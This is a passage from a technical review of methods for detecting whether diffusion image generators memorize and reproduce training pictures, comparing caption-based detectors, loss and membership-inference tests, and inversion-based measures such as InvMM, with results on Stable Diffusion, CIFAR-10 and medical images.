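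They therefore add the direction of the gap. If the model has memorized a picture, then late in the process the densities with and without the prompt should both peak at that picture, so the prompt pushes the image in the direction it was already going. Their measure is a weighted sum of the size of the gap at high noise and the cosine of the angle between the gap and the empty-prompt score at low noise. They compute it without running the sampler, by giving the denoiser pure noise twice, once with the time step set to the noisiest level and once with it set to nearly clean. In the nearly clean case, the input is far from anything the denoiser was trained on at that time step, so their theorem about densities near a peak doesn't obviously apply, and the support for the method is mostly experimental.

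The table gives the share of memorized prompts that each detector caught at a 1% FPR in their comparison. They took the figures for the three older methods from Jeon and colleagues.

| What the detector measures | Stable Diffusion v1.4, one noise | v1.4, four noises | v2.0, one noise | v2.0, four noises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the words (Ren) | 11.6% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Size of the gap (Wen) | 89.6% | 94.4% | 73.9% | 87.6% |
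| Sharpness of the density (Jeon) | 90.8% | 98.2% | 74.0% | 89.5% |
| Size and direction of the gap (Asthana) | 93.5% | 98.4% | 79.1% | 89.0% |

The comparison used 500 memorized prompts for v1.4 and 219 for v2.0. With one noise, the newest method beat the next best by about 13 prompts on v1.4 and 11 on v2.0. With four noises, it differed from the sharpness method by only one prompt either way, but ran several times faster.

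*Broken Memories* reports that memorized prompts often gave images with oversharpened edges and broken textures under PNDM, a sampler that reuses predictions from earlier steps. The paper attributes this to guidance, which multiplies the gap between the predictions with and without the prompt by the guidance strength. When the gap is large, the sampler takes abnormally large steps, and PNDM carries the excess forward. The paper's detector measures how far the image moves at each step, compares this with the mean and standard deviation for 50 ordinary prompts, and uses the largest deviation in the whole run as the score. The same signal appears with DDIM, even when the finished image looks fine.

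This detector is about as accurate as the earlier method it was meant to improve on, which measures the size of the gap. With eight generations per prompt and all steps, it caught 99.2% of the memorized prompts at a 1% false positive rate, while the earlier method caught 98.8%, a difference of two prompts in 500. With one generation, it caught 90.4% and the earlier method caught 91.4%. The similarity isn't surprising, because the size of each step depends heavily on the size of the gap.

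The attention method did far better here than in the table, at 62.2% with one generation. *Broken Memories* ran it over all the steps, whereas Asthana and Belagiannis compared methods that don't denoise at all, so neither figure shows how well the method works in general.

### Why a test of the caption is not a test of the picture

A detector that relies on a caption tests only that caption. A high score means that the prompt steers the model strongly towards some image, but an image owner would still have to generate that image to see whether it is their picture.

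A low score is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues describe three kinds of memorized prompt in Webster's collection. Some return the picture they were paired with in training, some return an exact copy of a training picture that had a different caption, and the rest return a partial copy with changes in colour or style. If a picture comes back only under another picture's caption, its own caption could get a low score.

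This may help explain why 311 of the 446 captions in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never returned their own picture in 20 attempts, even though all 446 came from a collection of memorized prompts. Chance may also account for some of these failures, since 20 misses are compatible with a regeneration probability of up to 14% per attempt.

A rough guess at the caption is not enough either. Wen and colleagues found that copying often depends on one or two words in the prompt. Changing those words largely stopped it, while extensive changes to the others made little difference. These words were sometimes symbols or seemingly trivial words that a person would hardly think to include. But avoiding an obvious word may not prevent a copy. The image service Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" because they produced images close to the famous photograph of the Afghan girl, and Wen and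 colleagues report that other prompts could still recreate it.

If the owner leaves the prompt empty, the gap is the difference between two identical predictions, so it is zero for every picture. Asthana and Belagiannis suggest that their low-noise signal should suit tests that begin from an image, because a finished image is already at the low-noise end of the process. However, their signal still compares predictions with and without a prompt, and they ran all their detection experiments on prompts.

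### Models that take no prompt

An unconditional model takes no captions, so a tester has no right caption to look for. Such a model can still copy its training pictures often, even though no caption pulls many starting noises towards one picture. The study by Dar and colleagues, whose final version *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published online in August 2025, shows this for the kind of model a hospital might build.

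Dar and colleagues trained seven unconditional latent diffusion models on medical images, using two designs for each of the three-dimensional datasets and one for the X-rays. They generated as many images from each model as it had trained on. They report that, on average, the models copied 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies.

| Training data | Training images | Share of training images copied | Share of generated images that were copies |
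|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans of coronary arteries | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| MRI scans of knees | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| MRI scans of brains | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

These numbers depend on how a copy is defined. Dar and colleagues trained a similarity network on each dataset and used it to compare every training image with its closest match among held-out real images. They set the cut-off so that 5% of these pairs would count as copies. For the X-rays, a model that copied nothing would therefore have a rate of roughly 5%, and 33% is far above that. For the CT and knee scans, there were about four times as many generated images as held-out real ones, which gives more chances of a close match, so the expected rate without copying would be somewhat higher than 5%.

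A person also labeled 100 pairs for most of the models. On the X-rays, the rule caught 83.3% of the pairs that the person called copies and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the estimate from 33% to about 35%. The copies may not all have been near-exact, however. The copied knee scans kept the overall structure but lost small details, and the network is designed to count flipped or rotated versions as copies. A blurred scan may still reveal whose knee it is, but it would not necessarily meet a strict pixel-level definition of memorization.

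The training sets were small, and Dar and colleagues found that more training data and smaller models reduced copying, so the percentages don't apply to a generator trained on millions of images. They do show that a model that takes no prompt can still copy its training images.

The X-rays that failed to appear may still have been memorized. About 5,450 of the 10,000 generated X-rays were copies. If every training image had been equally likely to be copied, about 42% of the training images should have appeared at least once, but only 33% did. This suggests that the model produced some X-rays repeatedly and others too rarely to appear reliably in one batch.

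Chen, Ma and colleagues tried to give unconditional models a substitute for the missing prompt in a 2024 paper called *Extracting Training Data from Unconditional Diffusion Models*. They trained a classifier on images that the model itself had generated, so that it could assign a label to a noisy image at any time step. During sampling they added the classifier's gradient to the model's score:

new score = score + w · ∇ log Pr(label | xₜ)

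This pulls the generation towards images with the chosen label, and the weight w sets how strongly. Chen and colleagues reported that the method extracted training pictures of celebrities' faces where earlier methods had failed. They were looking for any training picture, but someone with a single target could use the classifier to find the target's label and then steer the generation towards that label.

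How much this helps depends on how specific the label is. Suppose the target picture has a regeneration probability of one in a million, and its label covers 1% of the model's outputs. If the steering restricted the model to that 1%, the probability would rise to one in 10,000, and a tester would need about 30,000 samples instead of three million for a 95% chance of a match. A narrower label would help more, but a classifier narrow enough to recognize only the target picture would contain much of the information needed to draw it, so a copy made with its help would not show that the generator had stored the picture.

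## Training loss and membership tests as evidence of memorization

If a tester has the target picture, the test that takes the least computation is to add noise to the picture, have the denoiser estimate the original, and measure the error. Training repeated this calculation millions of times and adjusted the denoiser to reduce the error, so a memorized picture should give an unusually low error. The tester does not have to generate images or search them for a match, but must be able to feed noisy images to the denoiser and read its predictions. A service that returns only finished images does not allow this.

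### Two versions of the loss

The noise-prediction loss is the training loss, ‖ε − ε̂‖², averaged over many time steps and draws of noise for the target picture alone. The clean-image loss measures the error in the estimated picture instead:

clean-image loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² = average of ((1 − aₜ)/aₜ) · ‖ε − ε̂‖²

Both come from the same predictions and differ only in the weight each time step gets. The extra factor is about 0.01 when the picture is almost clean (aₜ = 0.99) and 199 when it is almost pure noise (aₜ = 0.005).

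Ma and colleagues tested both losses on an unconditional model trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over 16 draws of noise and 50 time steps. They compared 99 training pictures that they counted as memorized, because they had turned up among a million random samples, with 1,000 other training pictures. The noise loss had an AUC of 0.981, but at a 1% false positive rate it identified only 41 of the 99. If the same rates held across all 50,000 training pictures, a tester would flag about 540, and only one in 13 of those would be among the 99.

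The clean-image loss did far worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.180. In 82% of the pairs of one memorized and one non-memorized picture, the memorized picture had the higher error. This is probably because the loss gives the most weight to the noisiest steps, where an unconditional denoiser can do little better than predict the average training picture. The error at those steps is roughly the distance between the target picture and that average, so a picture with strong contrasts gets a high loss even if the model has memorized it perfectly.

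Ma and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion v1.4 the training captions, and the clean-image loss reached an AUC of 0.992. A caption can bring the denoiser's estimate close to a memorized picture at the first step, so the noisiest steps become informative.

The noise loss also depends on the picture. Suppose an unseen picture of a clear sky has a loss of 0.02, and a picture of a crowded market has a loss of 0.10 if unseen and 0.05 if memorized. Ranking by loss would make the unseen sky look more memorized than the memorized market. Ma and colleagues conclude that the losses of different pictures are not "fundamentally commensurable". Their CIFAR-10 comparison did not match the two groups for complexity, so part of the 0.981 could also come from the memorized pictures being easier to denoise.

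### Comparing with models that never saw the picture

One remedy is to find out what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the picture. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, define a score along these lines:

M(x) = log P(x | all the training data) − log P(x | the training data without x)

P is the probability density that the trained model gives to the picture, averaged over repeated training runs because each run starts from different random settings. A score of 0 means that including the picture in training does not change P, and a score of 10 means that including it multiplies P by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

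Retraining for every picture would take too much computation, so van den Burg and Williams split the data into ten parts and trained ten models, each without one of the parts. Every picture was in the training data of nine models and missing from one. They did this for ten different splits, training 100 models in all.

They tested the score on variational autoencoders, an older type of generator that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them. One handwritten digit had a log-likelihood of −178 when they left it out of the training data and −97 when they included it, so its score was about 80. Because −97 was close to the average for other pictures of the same digit, a tester with only the finished model would have seen nothing unusual, even though a model trained without the picture would have given it an extremely low likelihood.

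Because the log-likelihood of a diffusion model is hard to compute, testers usually use the training loss instead. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, this version of the score had an AUC of 0.418 and detected none of the 99 memorized pictures at a 1% false positive rate. Ma and colleagues ran the ten-part procedure only once, so each picture's "left out" figure came from a single model.

Duplicates may be a more basic reason for the failure. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, holding out one copy in a random ten-part split leaves the other in the training data about 90% of the time, so the model learns the photograph anyway. Van den Burg and Williams deliberately set duplicates aside to study unusual pictures that a model memorizes from a single example. But CIFAR-10 has hundreds of groups of near-duplicates, and duplication is a major cause of copying in diffusion models.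 A tester using the score should hold out all near-duplicates of a picture together.

The hospital could do this because it has the data and the training program, but the image owner could not. The hospital's score would measure what its training procedure tends to do with an X-ray, averaged over several models, so the one model it plans to release may differ. The hospital would also have to choose its own cut-off, because Van den Burg and Williams leave open what counts as a high score. They found that typical scores differ between datasets and even between classes of object within one dataset.

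### SecMI and PIA

Most research on these errors tries to establish whether a picture was in the training set, usually under the name "membership inference attack". *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023), an early study that tested models of faces and medical images, reports that the loss at low noise levels could reveal every training picture at a false positive rate of only 0.01%, though the task became harder as training sets grew.

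The plain loss is partly random, because the tester adds random noise and some noise samples are easier to remove. Two well-known tests instead use noise that the denoiser predicts, so they give the same result every time.

*Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduces SecMI (Step-wise Error Comparing Membership Inference). The method runs the DDIM steps backwards from the picture to a lightly noised version at time step 100 of 1,000, then takes one more step towards noise and one ordinary denoising step back. The detection score is the squared distance between the versions before and after these last two steps, and a small distance suggests a training picture. By the DDIM formula, this distance is a constant times the squared difference between the denoiser's noise predictions at the two steps. SecMI therefore measures whether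 the denoiser is consistent from one noise level to the next, while the plain loss compares the denoiser's prediction with the noise that the tester added.

PIA (Proximal Initialization Attack) takes only two calls to the denoiser. Kong, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization*, first give it the clean picture at time step 0 and call the noise it predicts n. They then mix n into the picture at a higher noise level t and run the denoiser again. The score is the distance between the two predictions:

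R = ‖n − ε̂(√aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · n, t)‖

A low R suggests that the picture was in the training set. A variant first rescales n to the typical size of the Gaussian noise used to train the denoiser.

The table gives the results Kong and colleagues report for an unconditional CIFAR-10 model. These results compare training pictures with held-out ones, so they measure membership, not memorization.

| Test | Calls to the denoiser | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
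|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 1 | 0.847 | 6.9% |
| SecMI | 12 | 0.881 | 9.1% |
| PIA | 2 | 0.885 | 13.7% |
| PIA with rescaled noise | 2 | 0.878 | 31.2% |

The AUCs are close together, but rescaling more than doubles the share of training pictures that PIA identifies at a low false positive rate, to about one in three.

Newer tests do better by considering the other training pictures near the one being tested. In *DIME*, Do and Alabi (2026) start from the ideal denoiser for a finite training set and combine the reconstruction error with a measure of how crowded that neighbourhood is. They report up to three times the true positive rate of earlier tests at a 1% false positive rate, with as few as two calls to the model.

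### Why membership tests failed on memorized pictures

Jiang and colleagues ran two membership tests, SecMI and PIA, without captions on the 152 memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4, and both performed close to random guessing. This is unexpected if a model fits its training pictures better than other pictures, because it should then fit memorized pictures best of all, and membership tests should find them easily.

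| Test | AUC against 1,200 other training pictures | AUC against 1,200 pictures outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 0.584 | 0.557 |
| PIA | 0.507 | 0.536 |

At a 1% FPR, neither test caught a single memorized picture in the first comparison. In the second, SecMI caught 3% and PIA none.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a membership test doesn't distinguish memorized pictures from other training pictures, since both are training data. That could explain the first comparison but not the second, in which the memorized pictures were the only training data and the tests still barely detected them.

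The missing captions are a more likely cause. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of everyday scenes and found that SecMI's AUC was 0.875 with the true captions, 0.820 with captions written by another model and 0.720 with an empty prompt. *Membership Inference on Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Conditional Likelihood Discrepancy* (2024) also finds that text-to-image models overfit more to a picture given its caption than to the picture alone. With an empty prompt, the denoiser may perform much the same on a memorized picture as on any other, even though the model would reproduce that picture if given the right caption.

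An unremarkable score from SecMI or PIA therefore gives the image owner almost no reassurance. A method by Jiang and colleagues that disturbs the reconstruction separated the same pictures almost perfectly without captions, so the model did contain the information needed to tell them apart. The hospital's unconditional model doesn't use captions, so the CIFAR-10 results are a better guide there.

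### Membership without copying, and copying without a low loss

A model can retain traces of a training picture without copying it. Duan and colleagues trained a model on half of CIFAR-10, generated 25,000 images, and compared them with the training half and the held-out half. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the overall statistics of two sets of images differ. The generated images were hardly closer to the training half (9.66) than to the held-out half (9.85), yet the membership test SecMI told the two halves apart with an AUC of 0.881. The Fréchet distance could miss a few exact copies among thousands of images, but copying can't explain why most of the training half was recognizable.

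A training picture can have a low loss even if the model never reproduces it. The denoiser might recover it slightly better than a similar unseen picture when most of it is visible, but never generate it from pure noise. The average loss over all time steps doesn't distinguish this slight advantage from the ability to rebuild the picture when very little of it is visible.

A model can also reproduce pictures that don't stand out on these measures. The 152 memorized pictures are the clearest case, since Stable Diffusion can reproduce them but neither membership test distinguished them from ordinary pictures. Ma and colleagues searched for starting noise that would make a model trained on 6,000 photographs of faces reproduce given pictures. The model reproduced some photographs from outside its training set almost exactly, although its loss on them under ordinary noise was higher than on its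 training pictures. The noise may have supplied much of the content, so this doesn't prove that the model had stored photographs it wasn't trained on. But it does show that no single level of loss separates the pictures a model can reproduce from those it can't.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between two measures of similarity. The loss measures squared error, while human judgments and SSCD scores reflect whether two images look the same. A picture full of grass or hair can have a high loss because the denoiser gets the fine texture wrong, even when the generated image is an obvious copy.

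Loss and copying tend to correlate. When Ma and colleagues trained their models for longer or duplicated some of the pictures, SecMI and their own measure of memorization both became better at recognizing training pictures. A hospital with 10,000 X-rays could use the loss to decide which to examine first with slower tests. It should compare each X-ray with held-out X-rays of similar complexity, or the selection will be mostly bland images.

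### Structural memorization

Research in 2026 gave a name to the traces that remain when nothing is copied. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, define structural memorization as a systematic difference in how a model treats training and unseen data, whether or not any of its outputs is a copy. They measure it at each noise level as a relative gap between average clean-image losses:

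G = (held-out loss − training loss) / training loss

If the average loss is 0.10 on training pictures and 0.12 on held-out ones, the held-out loss is 20% higher, so G is 0.2. In models trained on CIFAR and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labeled photographs, the gap was widest at medium noise levels. The gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller training sets.

A toy model shows why the gap in error between training and held-out data is largest at medium noise. Kaiser and Kollmann placed training points and held-out points alternately around a circle and worked out the ideal denoiser exactly. At high noise, it predicts the centre of the circle for every point, so training and held-out points have similar errors. At medium noise, it pulls each noisy point towards the nearest training points, which is correct for a noisy training point and wrong for a held-out one. Real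 denoisers make errors that blur this pull, and at low noise they leave points roughly where they are, so the gap closes again.

This agrees with Dodson and colleagues' finding that the middle steps determine whether a generation becomes a copy. It also suggests that a tester should examine the loss at medium noise separately, because averaging over all time steps dilutes the signal from the most informative ones.

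Kaiser and Kollmann then had the model predict finished images from partly denoised ones, and measured how similar the predictions were to training and held-out pictures of the same class. As training went on, the predictions improved and became more similar to both groups, but their similarity to the training pictures increased more.

These are averages over large groups. A gap of 0.2 could mean that the model denoises every training picture a little better, or that it denoises a few far better and the rest no better than unseen pictures. Individual patients face an unusual risk only in the second case. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how the drift towards the training set relates to copying in finished images.

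### A membership test that needs only prompts

The tests described so far all need access to the denoiser, which companies that sell image generation rarely give. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called SD-MIA that uses only prompts and finished images. It relies on the idea that training ties a picture to a range of similar captions, so the model still produces something close to the picture when the caption changes slightly.

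A language model rewrites the picture's caption in three ways, changing the wording, the artistic style or the content. The tester generates ten images from each new caption and scores their similarity to the picture, using both the images and automatic descriptions of them. The test averages the highest scores and subtracts the corresponding score for the original caption. If the original caption is unavailable, another model can write one, with a small loss of accuracy. The method can't work on an unconditional model.

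Qi and colleagues evaluated the test on four versions of Stable Diffusion, using training and held-out pictures selected to resemble each other. The AUC was between 0.66 and 0.67, and the test identified 14% to 18% of the training pictures at a 5% false positive rate. On versions 1.2 to 1.5, the plain loss, SecMI and PIA all had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.56. Duan and colleagues had earlier reported an AUC of 0.707 for SecMI on version 1.4, but their training and held-out pictures came from different collections, so SecMI may have been detecting the difference between the collections.

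On version 3.5, SecMI's AUC fell to 0.347, which means that the held-out pictures usually looked more like training data than the real training pictures did. The held-out pictures were recent photographs from Flickr, which may have been easier to denoise even after the matching.

For one picture, the new test is weak evidence even of membership. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that version 1.4 trained on a photograph. If the test flags the photograph at the 5% FPR threshold, the chance rises to about 76%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 47%. The test does much better on collections, with an AUC above 0.95 for sets of 30 pictures, so a photographer could use it to argue that a company had trained on a portfolio. That result would not show whether the model can reproduce any particular photograph in the portfolio, but the images generated during the test might, so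 they are worth checking for near-exact copies.

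## Measuring how much starting noise leads to the picture

A tester who has the target picture can estimate what share of starting noise leads to it, even if no random sample has produced a copy. The tester uses inversion to find one noise array that leads to the picture, then measures how much of the surrounding noise also leads to it.

Finding one array of starting noise that leads to the picture is weak evidence of memorization, because Jiang and colleagues could rebuild ordinary pictures from inverted noise as well as memorized ones. If the model often generates the picture, that array should lie in a large region of noise where every array gives a copy. Researchers have tried to measure this region by tracing a small sphere around the picture back to the noise, and by searching for the broadest distribution of noise that still gives copies.

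### How much a small sphere grows

Hasegawa and Yasuda (2025), in *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models*, use a differential equation, which is what DDIM becomes when its steps are infinitely small. The equation carries each picture to exactly one noise array, and in reverse it carries that array back to the picture. If m rises with the noise level and s is the score, it reads

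dx = −[x + s(x)] dm

The first term shrinks x towards zero. The score points towards denser regions, so subtracting it pushes x away from them. Near a training picture, this push drives neighbouring points apart.

If the training set contains a single picture y and the denoiser is ideal, the equation has an exact solution:

x = √aₜ · y + √(1 − aₜ) · C

This is the mixing equation from the first section, with a fixed array C in place of the random noise. When aₜ is close to 1, every C gives nearly the same picture. When aₜ is close to 0, the points spread over the whole noise space, as expected, because this model turns every starting noise into y.

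When there are several training pictures, each one also repels the points around the others. Hasegawa and Yasuda conjecture that every training picture has its own separate region of noise, and that the volume of this region represents the chance of generating the picture. They illustrate the idea in two dimensions with up to five points, but have no proof for real images.

To measure the growth, they place points around the picture at a distance of 0.05, each in a direction perpendicular to the others. They move the picture and the points one step towards noise and record how much each distance has grown. Before the next step, they make the directions perpendicular again and reset the distances. The volume growth is the product of all the recorded factors:

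growth = ∏ₜ ∏ₖ ‖xₜ₊₁⁽ᵏ⁾ − xₜ₊₁⁽⁰⁾‖ / ‖xₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − xₜ⁽⁰⁾‖

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the picture and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th point around it. If two directions stretch by factors of 2 and 3 in one step, and by 1.5 and 1 in the next, the area grows by a factor of 2 × 3 × 1.5 × 1 = 9.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so measuring the full volume would require 3,072 directions. Hasegawa and Yasuda used 100, which lets them compare pictures but not calculate a probability. With 1,000 steps, this takes about 101,000 calls to the denoiser for each picture, roughly as much computation as generating 100 images with a 1,000-step sampler.

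The first test used a deliberately overfitted model. It was trained on 64 CIFAR-10 pictures and their mirror images, for 300,000 passes through these 128 pictures. The average growth was e^594 for the training pictures and e^373 for 128 unseen pictures. If that growth is spread evenly over the 100 directions, each direction stretched about 380-fold around a training picture and 42-fold around an unseen one.

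The harder test used a model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Hasegawa and Yasuda compared the 1,280 pictures recovered in the 2023 extraction experiments with 1,280 others. The memorized pictures generally had higher growth, and the difference between the averages was significant at the 1% level in a t-test.

This is weak evidence that the method can classify a single picture. With 1,280 pictures in each group, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant in the same t-test, yet it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53. The real difference may be much larger, but Hasegawa and Yasuda report no AUC. The labels are also uncertain, because the 1,280 pictures came from other models, and a new model may have memorized a somewhat different set.

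Some pictures outside the 1,280 had a growth above e^550. These were often nearly a single colour, or showed a small object against a large plain background. Hasegawa and Yasuda could not find the reason and left it for future work.

A likely explanation comes from the standard formula for how a density changes when an equation stretches space. If the tester used all 3,072 directions and z is the noise array where the picture ends up, then approximately

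log-density of the picture = log-density of z under the Gaussian + log(growth)

Growth therefore mostly determines how much density the model gives to the picture. In a plain picture, each pixel closely predicts its neighbours. A model that has learned this will give plain pictures a high density, including ones that were not in its training data. The training loss in the previous section had the same weakness.

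The formula also shows that volume alone doesn't give a probability, because starting noise is denser in some places than in others. The sphere is so small that its points differ from the picture by less than one grey level per pixel on average, but the regeneration probability depends on a wider region that includes every near-exact copy.

Hasegawa and Yasuda found that a single direction and a single step were enough to separate the averages of the two groups, which reduces the work to a few calls to the denoiser. When they ranked all of CIFAR-10 this way, the pictures at the top tended to have simple compositions and those at the bottom were more complex, so the short version may be sorting pictures largely by simplicity.

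### Finding the broadest noise that still gives copies

Ma and colleagues look for a whole distribution of starting noise that leads to the picture. Their score is called InvMM, for "inversion-based measure of memorization". Let q be a distribution of starting noise, and S(q) the chance that noise drawn from q gives a copy. Then

InvMM = the smallest KL(q ‖ standard Gaussian) for which S(q) = 1

The KL divergence measures how far q is from the ordinary noise the model starts from. If the divergence is 0, q is ordinary noise and every sample is a copy of the picture. A low divergence indicates strong memorization, and a high one means only very unusual noise leads to the picture.

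Ma and colleagues restrict q to Gaussians in which each number i in the array has its own mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and varies independently of the rest. The divergence is then

KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1)

Suppose q has 3,072 numbers, all with a mean of 0. If every variance is 0.9, each number contributes about 0.0027 nats, and the total is about 8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If every variance is 0.25, each contributes about 0.318 nats, and the total is about 977 nats. Because the contributions are summed over so many numbers, even a modest narrowing of the noise can produce a large total.

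There is a direct link to the regeneration probability. If q could take any shape, the smallest possible KL would equal −ln(regeneration probability). A Gaussian can't match every shape, so its KL is generally larger, which gives

regeneration probability ≥ e^(−KL)

A score of 8.2 nats would guarantee that at least one ordinary sample in about 3,800 is a copy, but a score of 977 nats would guarantee only a fraction of e^(−977), which is too small to be useful.

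The gap between the score and the true value depends on the shape of the region. If copies came from a thousand separate regions of equal size and q covered only one, the KL would be about 7 nats too high. Ma and colleagues report many signs that the real shape is complex and suggest that a neural network might fit it better than a Gaussian. Until someone fits the region that way, a score may be high only because the Gaussian fits badly.

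### How the search works

The search starts with q equal to ordinary noise and adjusts the means and variances by gradient descent. It can't easily optimize the chance of a copy directly, so it uses the denoiser's error as a substitute. At each iteration, it adds noise drawn from q to the target picture at various time steps and tries to reduce

clean-image loss + λ · KL

The clean-image loss did worse than guessing as a detector on CIFAR-10, but it works better than the noise-prediction loss for measuring how much starting noise leads to the picture. This is because it gives the most weight to the noisiest steps, where the sampler determines the large shapes in the image.

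The weight λ balances rebuilding the picture against keeping the noise ordinary. With λ fixed at 1, the search failed on 92.4% of the photographs from one collection of faces and 99.7% of those from another. With λ at 0, it succeeded on all of them but found noise that was stranger than necessary, which made the pictures look less memorized than they were. Gradient descent can't choose λ either, because the KL is never negative. Reducing λ therefore always reduces the total, so λ would soon become too small for the penalty to matter.

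Ma and colleagues therefore adjust λ with a rule like the one computers use to avoid internet congestion. On CIFAR-10, the program checks the clean-image loss every 50 iterations. If the loss has stopped improving, the program halves λ, which lets q move further from ordinary noise. Otherwise, it raises λ slightly. This version succeeded on all the faces, with lower scores than the search without a penalty.

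From time to time, the program draws starting noise from q, generates images with DDIM and compares them with the target. It stops as soon as the images match the target, because more optimization could make q needlessly unusual. A match means a distance of at most 1.0 between the SSCD lists, which is equivalent to an SSCD similarity of at least 0.5 if the lists, as vectors, have length 1. If the images still don't match after 2,000 iterations, the picture gets an infinite score.

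This test is looser than the definition, because S(q) = 1 requires every draw from q to give a copy, while the paper counts an inversion as successful if any drawn sample is close enough. (The paper also counts a picture as a failure if only some samples replicate it in the end, and the two rules are hard to reconcile.) If only a tenth of the draws give copies, the guarantee of e^(−KL) no longer holds. It is safer to use the scores to rank pictures than to estimate a probability.

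### How well InvMM detected memorized pictures

On the unconditional CIFAR-10 model, InvMM had an AUC of 0.997. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 89 of the 99 memorized pictures (a TPR of 0.899), more than twice as many as the noise-prediction loss did. On Stable Diffusion v1.4 without captions, it had an AUC of 0.994 and identified 64 of the 76 memorized pictures (a TPR of 0.842), though the test included only 50 ordinary pictures for comparison.

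The CIFAR-10 result partly reflects human judgment, and an automatic version would probably have done worse. On such small pictures, SSCD often accepted images that weren't copies and missed others that were, so Ma and colleagues reviewed the mistakes by eye and corrected the stopping points and scores.

The 99 lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 pictures included 89 of the memorized ones and ten others. Those ten may be false alarms, or they may be memorized pictures that a million random samples missed. The method is supposed to find such pictures, but a test whose labels come from random sampling counts them as errors.

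The results on faces are much less encouraging. Ma and colleagues trained a model on 250 celebrity photographs for three times the usual number of epochs, generated 10,000 images, and found copies of 120 of the photographs. If InvMM tracks how often a model copies each picture, these 120 photographs should have most of the 120 lowest scores. The reported overlap works out to 59 photographs, and choosing 120 of the 250 at random would give about 58. After four times the usual training, the model had copied 181 photographs and the overlap was 131, which is also what random choice would give.

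Ma and colleagues describe their scores as consistent with the sampling test and think that more samples would improve the agreement. They may be right, because a heavily trained model could have memorized nearly all 250 faces, and the order in which they turned up would then be partly luck. SSCD may also have mismatched similar faces. But a hospital's generator, trained on a fairly small collection of similar images, has more in common with this model than with the CIFAR-10 one. InvMM may be able to identify a few extreme cases in a large collection but not to rank patients by risk when a model copies many of their images.

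A different experiment gives better support. Ma and colleagues found 666 groups of near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, kept one picture from each and trained a new model. They scored those 666 pictures on both the old and new models and found less memorization in the new one. Since the pictures were the same both times, their complexity can't explain the change. A hospital could likewise score an X-ray on models trained with and without it.

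### Searching for a prompt as well

In a text-to-image model, the noise that produces a copy depends on the prompt, so InvMM searches for both at once. The language encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 splits a prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 49,408, with 75 positions available for the user's text. Gradient descent can't move smoothly from one token to another, so the search gives every token a probability at each position and feeds the model a weighted blend of their embeddings.

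A blend doesn't correspond to anything a user could type. When Ma and colleagues turned their most effective blends into real tokens, the model produced irrelevant images. Two existing methods that search for real tokens, AutoPrompt and PEZ, also failed to recover four pictures that the model almost always copied when given their captions. Ma and colleagues kept the blends as a worst-case test for developers, who can feed embeddings straight into their own models.

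To test how much the prompt could do alone, they kept the starting noise as ordinary Gaussian noise and optimized only the blend. They tested the 76 memorized pictures, 50 ordinary ones, and 50 "suspicious" ones, which had many duplicates in the training data but which the model did not reproduce when given their captions. For each picture, they tried ten prompts from the search, each with 100 starting noises and a range of guidance strengths, and checked the results by eye.

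With the best prompt, the generator reproduced 61 of the 76 memorized pictures from all 100 starting noises, and each of the other 15 from between 5 and 96. It reproduced none of the ordinary pictures and three of the suspicious ones, from 53, 87 and 100 starting noises. Any test that relied on the captions of these three pictures would have missed them.

The other 47 suspicious pictures may not be memorized, or the search may have missed the right prompts. Heavy duplication alone is evidently not a reliable sign that a model has memorized a picture.

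Ma and colleagues ran the same search on Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. They got very similar images but no copies, even for the 76 pictures that v1.4 had memorized. This suggests that the search produced copies from v1.4 because of something particular to that model. However, v2.1 also uses a different language encoder, which may have made the search harder.

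### Whether the search supplies the picture

The main objection to inversion is that a search that can adjust thousands of input numbers might encode the picture in the input and use the model only to decode it. Ma and colleagues provide some of the evidence for this. With no KL penalty, their search could invert almost any picture in Stable Diffusion. It also recreated some faces from outside a model's training set almost exactly (see the previous section). On the CIFAR-10 model, however, it failed on more than half of the training pictures even without the penalty, probably because that network is about a ninth the size of the models trained on faces.

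The KL penalty addresses the objection by measuring how much information the search put into the noise. A score of 8 nats is about 12 bits, enough to pick one possibility out of a few thousand. No detailed photograph fits into 12 bits, so if noise with that score reliably produces a copy, nearly all of the content must come from the model.

Higher scores are harder to interpret. A score of 977 nats is about 176 bytes, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 picture takes up 3,072 bytes. The model must have supplied most of the content, but that doesn't mean it memorized the picture. A good image model has learned what skies, faces and fur generally look like, so it can rebuild a picture that wasn't in its training data from a short description, much as a compression program can.

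Ma and colleagues argue that their scores are comparable between pictures because each measures the distance to the same standard Gaussian. The scores do share a unit, but a plain unseen picture should need less information than a complex one, so a tester still needs to compare a picture's score with those of similar unseen pictures.

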